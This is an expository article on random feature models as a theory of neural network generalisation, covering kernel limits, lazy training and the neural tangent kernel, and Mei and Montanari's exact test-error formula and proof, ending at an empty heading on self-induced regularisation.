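# Random feature models as a theory of neural network generalisation, and the assumptions their proofs need

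## The model: a neural network with a random, untrained first layer

A random feature model is a simple neural network with two layers of numbers, called weights, of which training changes only the second. The first layer's weights are drawn at random before any data is used. Training the model is therefore linear regression on a fixed list of nonlinear functions of the input, which mathematicians can analyse in enough detail to derive formulas for the error on new data. Training both layers makes a network much harder to analyse, because fitting it is then a non-convex optimisation problem with no closed-form solution to start from.

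Researchers therefore use the model as a stand-in for trained networks, mainly to study generalisation, meaning good predictions on data outside the training set. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples and can fit even random labels perfectly, yet they predict well, although classical statistical advice is to avoid models that large. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2020) derived exact formulas in which a random feature model behaves the same way. Researchers still disagree about how much such formulas reveal about networks that do train their first layer.

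### The predictor and the fit

An input is a vector x of d numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, has d = 784. The model computes p features from it. Feature number j takes a weighted sum of the inputs, ⟨w_j, x⟩, with a random weight vector w_j, and passes the result through a fixed scalar function σ, the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, σ(u) = max(0, u), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The prediction is a weighted total of the features:

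f(x) = Σ a_j σ(⟨w_j, x⟩), with j running from 1 to p.

Training fits only the coefficients a_1, …, a_p to the data. The function f can vary with x in complicated, nonlinear ways, but it is linear in the coefficients, and the whole theory depends on this linearity.

The training data are n pairs (x_i, y_i). Each label y_i equals f*(x_i), the value of an unknown target function, plus noise with mean zero and variance τ². Ridge regression chooses the coefficient vector a that minimises

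Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖a‖², with i running from 1 to n.

The penalty λ > 0 discourages large coefficients. To solve the problem, collect the features of all training inputs in an n × p matrix Z with entries Z_ij = σ(⟨w_j, x_i⟩). Setting the gradient to zero gives the linear system (ZᵀZ + λI)a = Zᵀy, and so

â = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy.

Rudi and Rosasco (2016) study this estimator, up to factors of n and p, in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*. Papers in this field scale λ differently, so a value of λ from one paper usually needs converting before it can be used in another.

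As λ tends to zero, the fit becomes "ridgeless". With fewer features than samples, this is ordinary least squares. With more features than samples, infinitely many coefficient vectors typically fit the labels exactly, and the ridgeless solution is the shortest of them. Gradient descent on the training error converges to the same vector if it starts from a = 0 and takes small enough steps. Mei and Montanari point out that stopping the descent early corresponds to a positive λ. Both results connect the ridge formula to gradient descent, which engineers use to train networks.

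### Training error, test error, and the roles of n, p and d

The training error is the average squared error on the n training samples. The test error is the expected squared error on a fresh sample. Some papers measure the test error against the fresh noisy label, and others against the target value f*(x). The first version is larger by exactly the noise variance τ², because the noise in a fresh label is independent of the predictor. Mei and Montanari use the target value.

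Test error splits into two parts. Hold the training inputs and the random weights fixed, and imagine repeating the fit many times with new label noise. Write f̂ for a single fitted predictor and f̄ for the average over the repetitions. Then, averaged over the noise,

test error = E(f*(x) − f̄(x))² + E(f̂(x) − f̄(x))².

The cross term is zero because f̂ − f̄ averages to zero. The term with f* is the bias, the error that would remain after averaging out the noise, and the other is the variance, the error caused by the noise. Textbooks often average over the draw of the training inputs as well. Under the convention above, error due to the particular inputs and random weights drawn counts as bias, so the bias can be large even when the labels contain no noise. This matters for double descent, the pattern in which test error falls, peaks near p = n and falls again as p grows, because Mei and Montanari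 find the peak in the bias as well as in the variance.

The sample size n sets how much information is available, and p sets how flexible the model is. Fitting every training label exactly means solving n equations in p unknowns, which is generally possible once p reaches n, the interpolation threshold. The input dimension d sets how hard the problem is. A linear function of x has d coefficients and a general quadratic one has roughly d²/2, so a thousand samples are plenty for a linear target in ten dimensions but far too few in ten thousand. In plain linear regression the number of coefficients is d, so enlarging the model means changing the data. Random features let p and d vary independently, which is one reason Mei and Montanari give for preferring them to linear regression as a model of overparametrisation.

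### The kernel limit

The fitted predictor has a second form, equal to the one above by a standard matrix identity. Let z(x) be the list of the p features of x. Then

f̂(x) = z(x)ᵀZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

Every entry of z(x)ᵀZᵀ and of ZZᵀ is an inner product between the features of two inputs. Divided by p, such an inner product is an average of p independent random terms, one for each weight vector. By the law of large numbers it settles down, as p grows, to

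K(x, x′) = E[σ(⟨w, x⟩)σ(⟨w, x′⟩)],

where the expectation runs over the random weights w. The function K is a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs. If λ grows in proportion to p, so that λ/p stays at a fixed value κ, the predictor tends to

f_K(x) = Σ α_i K(x_i, x), with α = (K_n + κI)⁻¹y,

where K_n is the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs. Statisticians know this method as kernel ridge regression. The individual weight vectors have disappeared from it, and only their distribution still matters.

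For some activations the average has a closed form. With the ReLU and standard Gaussian weights,

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖‖x′‖(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/(2π),

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. A network with infinitely many ReLU features therefore needs no more computing than an n × n linear system.

### A cheap substitute for kernel methods

Historically, the argument went the other way, from the kernel to the features. Kernel methods were among the best tools of the early 2000s, but the table K_n has n² entries, and solving the linear system takes on the order of n³ operations. Rahimi and Recht noted in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) that training a nonlinear kernel classifier on half a million examples could take days on a powerful workstation. They proposed choosing a kernel, finding random features whose inner products average to it, and running a fast linear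 method on a moderate number of those features.

Rahimi and Recht's main construction uses cosines. Bochner's theorem states that any continuous kernel that depends only on the difference x − x′ is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure, which after scaling is a probability distribution. Drawing w from that distribution and a phase b uniformly from 0 to 2π gives the feature √2 cos(⟨w, x⟩ + b), and the average product of this feature at two inputs equals the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, the weights w are Gaussian. Rahimi and Recht also bound the error of a variant that uses a cosine and a sine for each w. For one pair of inputs, the chance that an average over p draws differs from the kernel by more than ε is at most 2exp(−pε²/2). About 1,060 draws are therefore enough to come within 0.1 of the kernel value with 99 per cent probability, whatever the input dimension d. Accuracy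 for all pairs of inputs at once requires more draws, and the sufficient number in their bound grows roughly in proportion to d.

Random cosine features performed well in the experiments, with one exception. On the Adult dataset, a classification problem with 32,000 examples, ridge regression on cosine features from 500 draws misclassified 14.9 per cent of test points after 9 seconds of training. An exact kernel classifier took 7 minutes to reach 15.1 per cent. On the Forest Cover data, with 522,000 examples, cosine features from 5,000 draws had an error of 11.6 per cent, against 2.2 per cent for an exact method that ran for 44 hours. A different random construction, which sorts inputs into the cells of randomly placed grids, matched the 2.2 per cent in 25 minutes, so performance depended heavily on the choice of fixed feature map. Rahimi and Recht attributed the difference to the kind of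 task, arguing that smooth features suit interpolation, while Forest Cover is better served by something closer to memorising local detail.

A good approximation of the kernel does not by itself guarantee good predictions. Rahimi and Recht took up predictions in their follow-up of 2008, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, which bounds the excess error, meaning the expected loss of the fitted predictor minus the lowest expected loss in a reference class of functions. The bound is of order

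1/√n + 1/√p.

The reference class contains infinite weighted combinations of features in which no feature's weight exceeds a constant C times the probability density of drawing it. Any such function is an average over random draws, and an average of p bounded terms differs from its mean by order 1/√p, which gives the approximation error. The 1/√n term comes from choosing the coefficients using n samples instead of the full distribution. Taking p of order n balances the two terms and yields an excess error of order n^(−1/2). With many fewer features than samples, the 1/√p term dominates.

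The theorem applies to classification with labels ±1, a loss that changes at a bounded rate, features no larger than 1 in absolute value and coefficients no larger than C/p. It does not cover ridge regression or ReLU features with Gaussian weights, which are unbounded. The paper also compares random features with Adaboost, an algorithm that picks its nonlinear functions one at a time to suit the data. On three classification datasets, random features needed many more functions to reach a similar accuracy but reached it between ten and a thousand times faster. Each feature Adaboost chose therefore contributed more to accuracy than a random one, and the later arguments against the random feature model start from much the same observation.

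Rudi and Rosasco proved a sharper result for ridge regression. They assumed squared loss, bounded features and labels, and that the class of functions the kernel generates contains a best predictor. Under these assumptions, on the order of √n log n features are enough for an excess error of order n^(−1/2), the same guarantee as kernel ridge regression with the full n × n table. Computing time falls from order n³ to roughly n², and memory from n² to roughly n√n. For a million samples, √n log n is about 14,000, though the theorem multiplies this by a constant that may not be small.

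Guarantees of this kind are upper bounds, correct up to constants. Practitioners can use them to find how many features suffice, but not how the test error changes with p. A bound such as 1/√n + 1/√p always falls as p grows, so it cannot reproduce a peak in the error at the interpolation threshold. Explaining the behaviour of overparametrised networks requires formulas for the error itself.

### An infinitely wide network

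The same kernel had appeared a decade earlier, in work on neural networks with no interest in saving computer time. Radford Neal, then a doctoral student in Toronto, asked what a Bayesian should believe about a network's output before seeing any data, if all its weights are random and the number of hidden units (the features, in the present terms) goes to infinity. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, gives a short derivation. Let the coefficients a_j be independent, with mean zero and variance ω²/p. For any input x the output f(x) is then a sum of many small independent terms, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian in the limit. The products of different coefficients average to zero, so the covariance between the outputs at two inputs is

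E[f(x)f(x′)] = ω²K(x, x′),

with exactly the K defined above. (Williams also allows for a constant offset in the output, which adds a constant to the covariance.) A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process, and Neal's result is that a wide random network becomes one.

Conditioning this process on n noisy labels gives a mean prediction equal to the kernel ridge formula f_K, with κ equal to the noise variance τ² divided by ω². Kernel ridge regression, a random feature model with p → ∞ and Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide two-layer network therefore all make the same prediction. The kernel depends on the distribution from which the first-layer weights were drawn, not on the labels. So although Bayesian inference can in principle update the distribution over first-layer weights, in Neal's limit the network predicts as though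 that layer were fixed.

Williams compared finite and infinite networks on data with a single input variable. He found that a finite network usually needed hundreds of hidden units to match the infinite network's performance, although ten were sometimes enough.

### Hermite coefficients

The activation σ is a whole function, but the simplest exact error formulas use only a few numbers from it. To define them, suppose the inputs and weights have lengths that make the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ behave like a standard Gaussian variable G. This holds exactly if x has independent standard Gaussian coordinates and w has length 1, and approximately, in high dimension, if x is uniform on a sphere of radius √d. Mei and Montanari define

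μ0 = E[σ(G)], μ1 = E[Gσ(G)], μ*² = E[σ(G)²] − μ0² − μ1².

These quantities split the activation into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

σ(G) = μ0 + μ1G + μ*R(G),

where R(G) has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with G. The name comes from the Hermite polynomials 1, u, (u² − 1)/√2 and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian input. The number μ*² collects the squared coefficients of every polynomial from the quadratic upwards.

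For the ReLU all three numbers come from elementary integrals over the positive half-line. The mean of max(0, G) is μ0 = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The product Gσ(G) equals G² when G is positive and zero otherwise, so its mean is half of E[G²], which gives μ1 = 0.5. The square σ(G)² is the same random quantity, with mean 0.5 again. Hence

μ*² = 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 ≈ 0.091.

A ReLU feature has variance 0.25 + 0.091 = 0.341, so about 73 per cent of its variance comes from its linear part and 27 per cent from its nonlinear part. Most of the nonlinear part is quadratic, with the (u² − 1)/√2 term contributing 0.080 of the 0.091. The kernel splits in the same way. For two inputs of length √d at an angle θ, with weights of matching scale, K equals μ0² + μ1²cos θ plus terms in higher powers of cos θ, and the whole sum is 0.5 at θ = 0.

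The identity activation σ(u) = u has μ* = 0, so a model built on it can only represent linear functions. The square σ(u) = u² has μ*² = 2 and μ1 = 0, so its features have no linear part. Mei and Montanari's theorem for linear targets requires all three numbers to be nonzero. The limiting test error in the theorem depends on the activation only through the ratio μ1²/μ*², which is about 2.75 for the ReLU, and μ*², which rescales the penalty. Two activations with very different graphs can therefore have the same error curve.

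### Four terms from probability

A random quantity can have an exact formula only if it hardly fluctuates, so the proofs rely on assumptions about the data, the weights and the activation function that keep fluctuations small. Four terms recur in these assumptions.

A random variable X is sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian, up to a constant. This means there is a number K such that P(|X| > t) ≤ 2exp(−t²/K²) for every t > 0. Here K is a scale, not the kernel. Vaswani's *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML* lists this among several equivalent definitions. Every bounded variable is sub-Gaussian, including a coin flip with values ±1. The square of a Gaussian is not, because its tail shrinks only like exp(−t/2).

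A random vector X is sub-Gaussian if its projection ⟨X, v⟩ onto every unit vector v is a sub-Gaussian variable, with the same constant K for every v. A vector of d independent coin flips is an example, and its constant does not grow with d, a useful property in high-dimensional theory. A vector with a single nonzero coordinate, equal to √d, in a random position is bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian for each d, but its constant grows almost as fast as √d.

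A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple L of the change in its input: |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖. The ReLU is Lipschitz with L = 1, but u² is not Lipschitz because its slope increases without limit.

Concentration means that well-behaved (usually Lipschitz) functions of a high-dimensional random vector are close to their mean with high probability. For example, a vector's length is a Lipschitz function of the vector with constant L = 1, and the length of a vector of 10,000 independent standard Gaussian coordinates is almost always between 98 and 102. Any function of a standard Gaussian vector with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−t²/(2L²)), regardless of the vector's dimension d.

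A sub-Gaussian vector need not concentrate in this sense. One example is a vector X that equals zero with probability 1/2 and √2 times a standard Gaussian vector otherwise. Every projection of X is sub-Gaussian, with a constant that does not depend on d, but the length of X is either 0 or about √(2d), so it is almost never close to its mean. The definition of a sub-Gaussian vector controls linear functions of X, but the features of a random feature model are nonlinear.

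### Three views of the model

Researchers disagree about how the model relates to networks that train all their weights. Some argue that it explains wide networks, because training a sufficiently wide network can leave the first-layer weights almost unchanged ("lazy training"), so a theory of fixed features also describes the trained network. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) attributes much of the model's recent popularity to this connection. Others argue that networks work because training adapts the features to the target, which the model omits, and that a fixed random layer can need far more samples or features to learn the same function. A more modest position treats it as a test model for particular phenomena such as double descent. A proof in the random feature model shows that the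 phenomenon can occur without any feature learning, but not whether a trained network shows it for the same reason.

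## The case for: wide networks can train as if their features were fixed

Neal's Bayesian network predicts as though its first layer were fixed, but networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes every weight. The case for the random feature model therefore rests on lazy training in very wide networks. Many tiny changes to the first layer can add up to a large change in the output, so no single feature has to change much, and a linear model describes the network throughout training.

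### Why each weight moves so little

Take a network with its output divided by √p,

f(x) = (1/√p) Σ a_j σ(⟨w_j, x⟩),

and train both layers. The coefficients a_j start at ±1, the weight vectors w_j start at random values, and the inputs have length at most 1. Write r_i = f(x_i) − y_i for the residual on example i. The gradient of the loss ½Σr_i² with respect to w_j is

(a_j/√p) Σ r_i σ′(⟨w_j, x_i⟩) x_i, with i running from 1 to n.

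Because of the factor 1/√p, each weight vector moves a distance of order 1/√p if the length of training does not depend on p. Moving weight vector j this far changes term j of the output by order 1/√p × 1/√p = 1/p. All p changes reduce the same loss, so together they can change the output by order 1. A linear approximation has a much smaller error. For one neuron, the error is of order 1/√p times the square of the distance moved, which is p^(−3/2), so the p errors add up to at most order 1/√p. With a million neurons, constants aside, each weight vector moves by about a thousandth, and the network differs from its linear approximation by at most about the same amount.

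The argument still needs training to finish in a time that does not grow with p. With infinitesimally small steps, the vector of residuals obeys

dr/dt = −Θr,

where Θ is the n × n matrix of inner products between the gradients of f at pairs of training inputs. If the smallest eigenvalue of Θ starts at ρ and never falls below ρ/2, then ‖r‖² shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ρt), and the total movement is bounded. But Θ itself depends on the weights, and stays near its starting value only if they do. Proofs escape the circle by looking at the first moment when some weight vector has moved further than a chosen small distance. Up to that moment Θ has hardly changed, so the residuals have decayed exponentially and no weight vector can have moved by more than order 1/√p. For large p that is less than the chosen distance, so the moment never comes.

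*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the whole argument for smooth, bounded activations such as tanh. The only condition on the data is that the expected value of Θ at the start of training has no zero eigenvalue. But the widths it proves sufficient are enormous, between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 training inputs in 8 dimensions, and at least 10¹⁶ for 32 inputs in 16 dimensions. The theorem excludes the ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero.

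### Two linear models

Write Δa_j and Δw_j for the changes since the start of training. The linear approximation to the network is its initial output plus

(1/√p) Σ Δa_j σ(⟨w_j, x⟩) + (1/√p) Σ a_j σ′(⟨w_j, x⟩)⟨Δw_j, x⟩.

The sum with Δa_j is the random feature model. The sum with Δw_j is also linear in its coefficients, but its features are the products x_k σ′(⟨w_j, x⟩), and each neuron supplies d of them. A network that trains lazily in both layers therefore has p(d + 1) coefficients and can typically fit n labels once p is around n/d, whereas the random feature model reaches its interpolation threshold at p = n.

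The kernel of the full linear approximation is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined as the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs. For the network above it tends, as p grows, to

Θ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + ⟨x, x′⟩E[σ′(⟨w, x⟩)σ′(⟨w, x′⟩)].

With the ReLU and Gaussian weights, the added term is ‖x‖‖x′‖(π − θ)cos θ/(2π). It equals K when the two inputs are the same and is zero when they are at right angles, so the two kernels differ by more than a constant factor.

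Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the layers of a fully connected network of any depth become infinitely wide, its tangent kernel converges to a non-random limit at initialisation and stays constant during training. The limit at initialisation requires a Lipschitz activation. Their proof of constancy also requires a bounded second derivative, although they suspected that the result holds without it. They add that the hidden layers learn collectively, even though each neuron's output hardly changes. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) objects to the word "lazy" on these grounds. Both descriptions are consistent with the size of the change. If each of p features shifts by 1/√p, the feature vector shifts by about 1, which is small relative to its length of about √p but does not vanish as p grows.

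A formula for the test error of random features therefore does not automatically apply to a lazily trained network. The added term in the kernel is proportional to a_j², which was 1 in the set-up above. If the output coefficients a_j instead start near zero and stay small, this term becomes negligible and the network trains like the random feature model.

### Scale and step size

Width alone does not make training lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the effect to the scale of the model's output. They compared how much a gradient step lowers the loss with how much it changes the model's derivative. For squared loss, training is lazy when

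κ = ‖f_0 − y‖ · ‖D²f_0‖/‖Df_0‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here f_0 is the model at the start, and Df_0 and D²f_0 are its first and second derivatives in the weights. Multiplying the model by a constant α multiplies both derivatives by α. If the initial output is zero, κ then falls as 1/α, so almost any smooth model becomes lazy at a large enough scale, whatever its width. Large initial weights have a similar effect. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the output by 100, and training becomes lazy provided the initial output stays bounded, for instance because neurons come in pairs that cancel.

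Width affects κ through the factor in front of the sum. If the factor is 1/√p, κ tends to zero as the network widens, but if it is 1/p, κ does not, and the weight vectors keep moving noticeably however wide the network is. Chizat and colleagues tried both factors on data generated by a network of three ReLU neurons in 100 dimensions. As they widened the trained network, the test error grew under 1/√p and stayed close to zero under 1/p. They accept that the usual random initialisation of deep networks leads to the lazy limit, but argue that networks that perform well are far from that limit.

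The theory assumes a small learning rate. Gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss. A nonlinear network can avoid diverging at such rates by moving to a region of lower curvature, which changes its kernel. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports such changes in a four-layer network trained on about 2,000 images from two classes. When the curvature fell, the kernel usually became better aligned with the labels, often suddenly.

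### Stochastic gradient descent competes with random features

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee stated directly in terms of the random feature model. They train both layers of Σ a_j σ(⟨w_j, x⟩), without the factor 1/√p, by stochastic gradient descent with one fresh example per step. Inputs have length at most 1, labels are ±1, and the loss is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yf(x)). The activation has Lipschitz constant L, and σ(0) is at most L. At initialisation, the coefficient vector has length at most 1/√p and the first-layer weight matrix has norm at most √p.

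The trained network competes with every predictor that keeps the initial first layer and uses a coefficient vector of length at most C/√p, where C ≥ 1. This class includes coefficients of at most C/p each, the bound that Rahimi and Recht used in 2008. For a chosen accuracy ε, the theorem sets

p ≥ 64C⁶L²/ε⁴, step size ε/(8p), and T = 4C²/ε² steps.

At some step up to T, the network's expected loss is then at most ε above that of the best competitor. (The constants are approximate, since the proof first gives a bound of 4ε and then rescales ε.) With C = L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this requires 640,000 neurons and 400 steps. Raising C to 10 increases the required width to 6.4 × 10¹¹ neurons. Since each step uses one example, T is also the sample size n, and substituting ε = 2C/√n turns the width condition into p ≥ 4C²L²n². Rahimi and Recht needed only order n features when they fitted the output layer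 alone.

The constant L limits the gradient of the first layer, and so the speed at which the weights move. It also limits how far the features move for a given movement of the weights. Together, these limits mean the feature vector moves by at most 2Ltε after t steps. The loss of a competitor whose coefficient vector has length C/√p therefore changes by at most (C/√p) · 2LTε = 8C³L/(ε√p). Requiring this change to be at most ε gives the width condition.

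The third use is in the output layer. For given features, the loss is convex in the coefficients, so a standard theorem on online convex optimisation bounds the average loss relative to that of any fixed choice of coefficients. The bound depends on the norm of the feature vector, which is at most 2L√p. The printed proof omits a factor of L² here. The stated step size is therefore safe for L ≤ 1, which covers ReLU and tanh, but steeper activations may need smaller steps and more of them.

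This argument does not use second derivatives of σ, so it covers the ReLU, which Zhu's theorem does not. Upper bounds on the error of random features carry over to the trained network, but exact error curves do not, because the network may do far better. Yehudai and Shamir regarded this as a serious limitation, and most of their paper proves limits on what fixed features can learn.

### How far practical networks move

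Most measurements on practical networks are evidence against lazy training. Chizat and colleagues trained two widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They forced the networks into the lazy regime by multiplying their outputs by 10⁷, and confirmed that the ReLUs stayed on or off for the same inputs throughout training.

| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
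|---|---|---|
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Random features, from earlier work | not given | 84.2 |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4 | 91.0 |

Lazy training lowered test accuracy by 28 points in one network and 34 in the other. Part of that drop is a failure of optimisation, because the lazy networks did not fit even their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned linear problem that gradient descent solves too slowly. Random features are probably a better measure of what a fixed representation can do on this task, and they score 5.5 to 6.8 points below the standard networks.

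In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured when the useful features appear. They trained a ResNet normally up to a chosen epoch (one epoch is a pass through the data), replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training. Linearising after three or four epochs instead of at the start cut the test error by at least a factor of three. Linearising after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs matched full training. The early advantage of nonlinear training persisted at very small learning rates, so large steps cannot fully explain it.

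The gap can also widen with more data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found realistic settings in which a network's error falls with sample size at a faster power-law rate than its tangent kernel's error. They also found that the kernel changed through most of training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) instead reports that the kernel of a vision transformer trained for 800 epochs changed sharply in the first 50 and was nearly constant afterwards, though it was measured on only ten data points. Even there, training had changed the kernel from its random starting point before it settled.

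In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained transformer language models of up to 1.9 billion parameters under different rules for scaling each layer's contribution with depth. Dividing by the square root of the depth makes the layers increasingly lazy as the network deepens, while dividing by the depth itself does not. Relative to a common baseline, the square-root rule wasted about 20 per cent of the compute at the best network shape and 24 per cent at 179 layers, while the non-lazy rule saved 11.8 and 34.4 per cent respectively. Some of the difference arose because they tuned learning rates on shallow models, and these rates carried over to deep models only under the non-lazy rule.

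Some parts of a transformer can nevertheless stay random while the model relies on features learned in other layers. Dong (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze the query and key weights, which determine where the model attends, and found that the model remained competitive at language modelling. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports that freezing all attention weights hardly affected accuracy except on one task, whereas also freezing the intermediate feedforward layers usually lowered it.

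### The defenders' reply

Defenders answer that the theorems describe a limit that networks approach as they widen. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2020) found that two classic convolutional networks deviated significantly from their tangent kernels, but less so when widened. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), however, the change in the kernel shrank with width for fully connected networks but remained large for convolutional ones. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) concluded from tests in several domains that wide architectures do not behave as the limit predicts.

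The proofs may also require far larger widths than necessary. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) derives an equivalence with the tangent kernel at a width proportional to n, where an earlier result needed n³. Better bounds make the lazy regime easier to reach without making it more accurate.

The case is stronger for fine-tuning, because a pretrained network starts close to a good solution. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) compares kernels inside LLaMA 3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions. Their alignment, which is 1 for kernels identical up to scale, exceeded 0.95 at every depth and position tested, with a median of 0.980. The paper does not call this exact laziness.

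Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller language model, with a penalty for moving away from its pretrained weights. On a sentiment task, a strong penalty reduced the weights' distance from their pretrained values from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6 to 91.2 per cent. The gap between the network's outputs and those of its linear approximation shrank much less, from 2.79 to 2.30, so staying near the pretrained weights did not make the network nearly linear. The features that stay roughly fixed in fine-tuning come from pretraining, so these results support a linear theory of fine-tuning but not the assumption that the features are random.

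## The exact test error curve in the simplest solvable setting

For random features with ridge regression, Mei and Montanari derived the whole test error curve, not just an upper bound. Their derivation relies on a very symmetric setting in which the inputs have no structure.

### The assumptions

The theorem assumes the following.

- The inputs are independent and uniform on the sphere of radius √d, and the weight vectors are independent and uniform on the unit sphere.
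- The numbers n, p and d grow together, with n/d and p/d tending to positive constants (the proportional regime).
- The target is a constant, plus a linear function ⟨β, x⟩ with ‖β‖² tending to F1², plus a random nonlinear function with mean square F*².
- The label noise, with variance τ², is independent of the inputs and has a finite fourth moment.
- The activation σ and its derivative grow at most exponentially, and μ0, μ1 and μ* are all nonzero.
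- The penalty stays positive. In the scaling of the ridge formula used so far, λ/d tends to a fixed positive number.

The condition on σ is mild enough to allow ReLU and sigmoid, and σ can have kinks and need not be Lipschitz. Requiring the data to be uniform on a sphere is a severe restriction, because such data have no clusters, preferred directions or correlation between coordinates.

The nonlinear part of the target is a Gaussian process whose covariance at two inputs depends only on the angle between them, and it has no constant or linear component. One example is the quadratic form (F*/d)(⟨x, Gx⟩ − Tr G), where the d² entries of G are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The same draw of this function applies to every sample, so it is not label noise. Its randomness is mainly a convenience for the proof. In simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, Mei and Montanari used fixed functions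 such as x_1 + x_1x_2/√2 instead, and the formula still matched the results.

### The formula and its two equations

Under these assumptions the test error tends to

F1²·B + (F*² + τ²)·V + F*²,

where B and V are fixed numbers that depend on n/d, p/d, the penalty and the activation. For a linear target, F1²B is the bias and τ²V the variance. The convergence holds for single draws of the data and weights, not just for averages over many draws.

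Two unknowns, r and s, determine both B and V. They are the limits of

μ*√(λ/d)·Tr(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ and μ*√(λ/d)·Tr(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where Z is the n × p feature matrix. The first trace adds up 1/(eigenvalue + λ) over the p directions in coefficient space, so r is large when the data leave many of those directions almost free. The second does the same over the n samples. With ζ² = μ1²/μ*² and u = √(λ/d)/μ*, the two numbers solve

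r = (p/d) / (u + s + ζ²s/(1 + ζ²rs)),

s = (n/d) / (u + r + ζ²r/(1 + ζ²rs)).

Mei and Montanari state the equations for complex numbers. At the point where they evaluate the error, both unknowns are purely imaginary, so dividing out the imaginary unit gives the real form above. The denominator in the first equation measures how strongly the penalty and the samples constrain a typical feature's coefficient. The penalty contributes u, the feature's nonlinear part contributes s, and the feature's linear part contributes the last term. The factor 1 + ζ²rs shrinks that last term because the linear parts of all p features share the same d directions and partly duplicate one another.

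Multiplying out and subtracting one equation from the other gives u(r − s) = (p − n)/d. As the penalty vanishes, u tends to zero, so if p > n, r grows without bound and s tends to zero. The reverse happens if p < n. In both cases, the product rs stays finite and depends only on the smaller of n/d and p/d.

### How the proof works

Substituting the ridge solution into the test error gives an expression in three random objects: the inverse (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹, the target values at the training inputs, and the p × p matrix U of average feature products at a fresh input. Rotating all inputs and weights together does not change their distribution, so a random vector of the same length can replace the fixed vector β. Averaging over β, the nonlinear part, and the noise then turns the expression into traces of matrix products.

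The matrix U also simplifies. Two independent weight vectors have an inner product of about 1/√d, so the square and higher powers of that inner product are negligible off the diagonal. Apart from a constant part, which the proof treats separately, U is therefore close to μ1²WWᵀ + μ*²I, where the rows of W are the weight vectors. This leaves three traces T1, T2 and T3, with

test error ≈ F1²(1 − 2T1 + T2) + (F*² + τ²)T3 + F*².

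These traces also contain W, the inputs and the linear part of Z, so the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ do not determine them. Mei and Montanari therefore use a larger matrix A of size p + n. Its off-diagonal blocks contain Z and Zᵀ, and its blocks also include multiples of the other matrices, scaled by five parameters. The derivative of log det M with respect to a parameter t is Tr(M⁻¹ ∂M/∂t), so the first and second derivatives of log det(A − ξI) with respect to the five parameters, evaluated at zero, give T1, T2 and T3.

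The remaining step is to compute the log-determinant. Its derivative in ξ is minus the trace of (A − ξI)⁻¹, and the standard method for such traces in random matrix theory is to remove one row and the matching column. The corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse is 1/(a − bᵀM⁻¹b), where a is the diagonal entry of the original matrix, b is the rest of its row, and M is the matrix left after the removal. If b were independent of M, bᵀM⁻¹b would concentrate near a simple function of the trace of M⁻¹. Removing one of the p + n rows and its matching column hardly changes the trace, so the trace would satisfy a self-consistent equation.

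Here b and M are not independent, because the inputs that determine the removed feature also determine the remaining ones. The proof first replaces the spherical vectors with Gaussian ones, whose components in perpendicular directions are independent. It then splits every input and every other weight vector into a part along the removed feature's weight vector and a part perpendicular to it. The dependence comes from the parts along that vector, which change M only by a low-rank matrix that the proof handles explicitly. Removing a feature gives the equation for r, and removing a sample gives the equation for s. Integrating over ξ recovers the log-determinant, and its derivatives give B and V as ratios of polynomials in rs, ζ², n/d and p/d.

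### Self-induced regularisation

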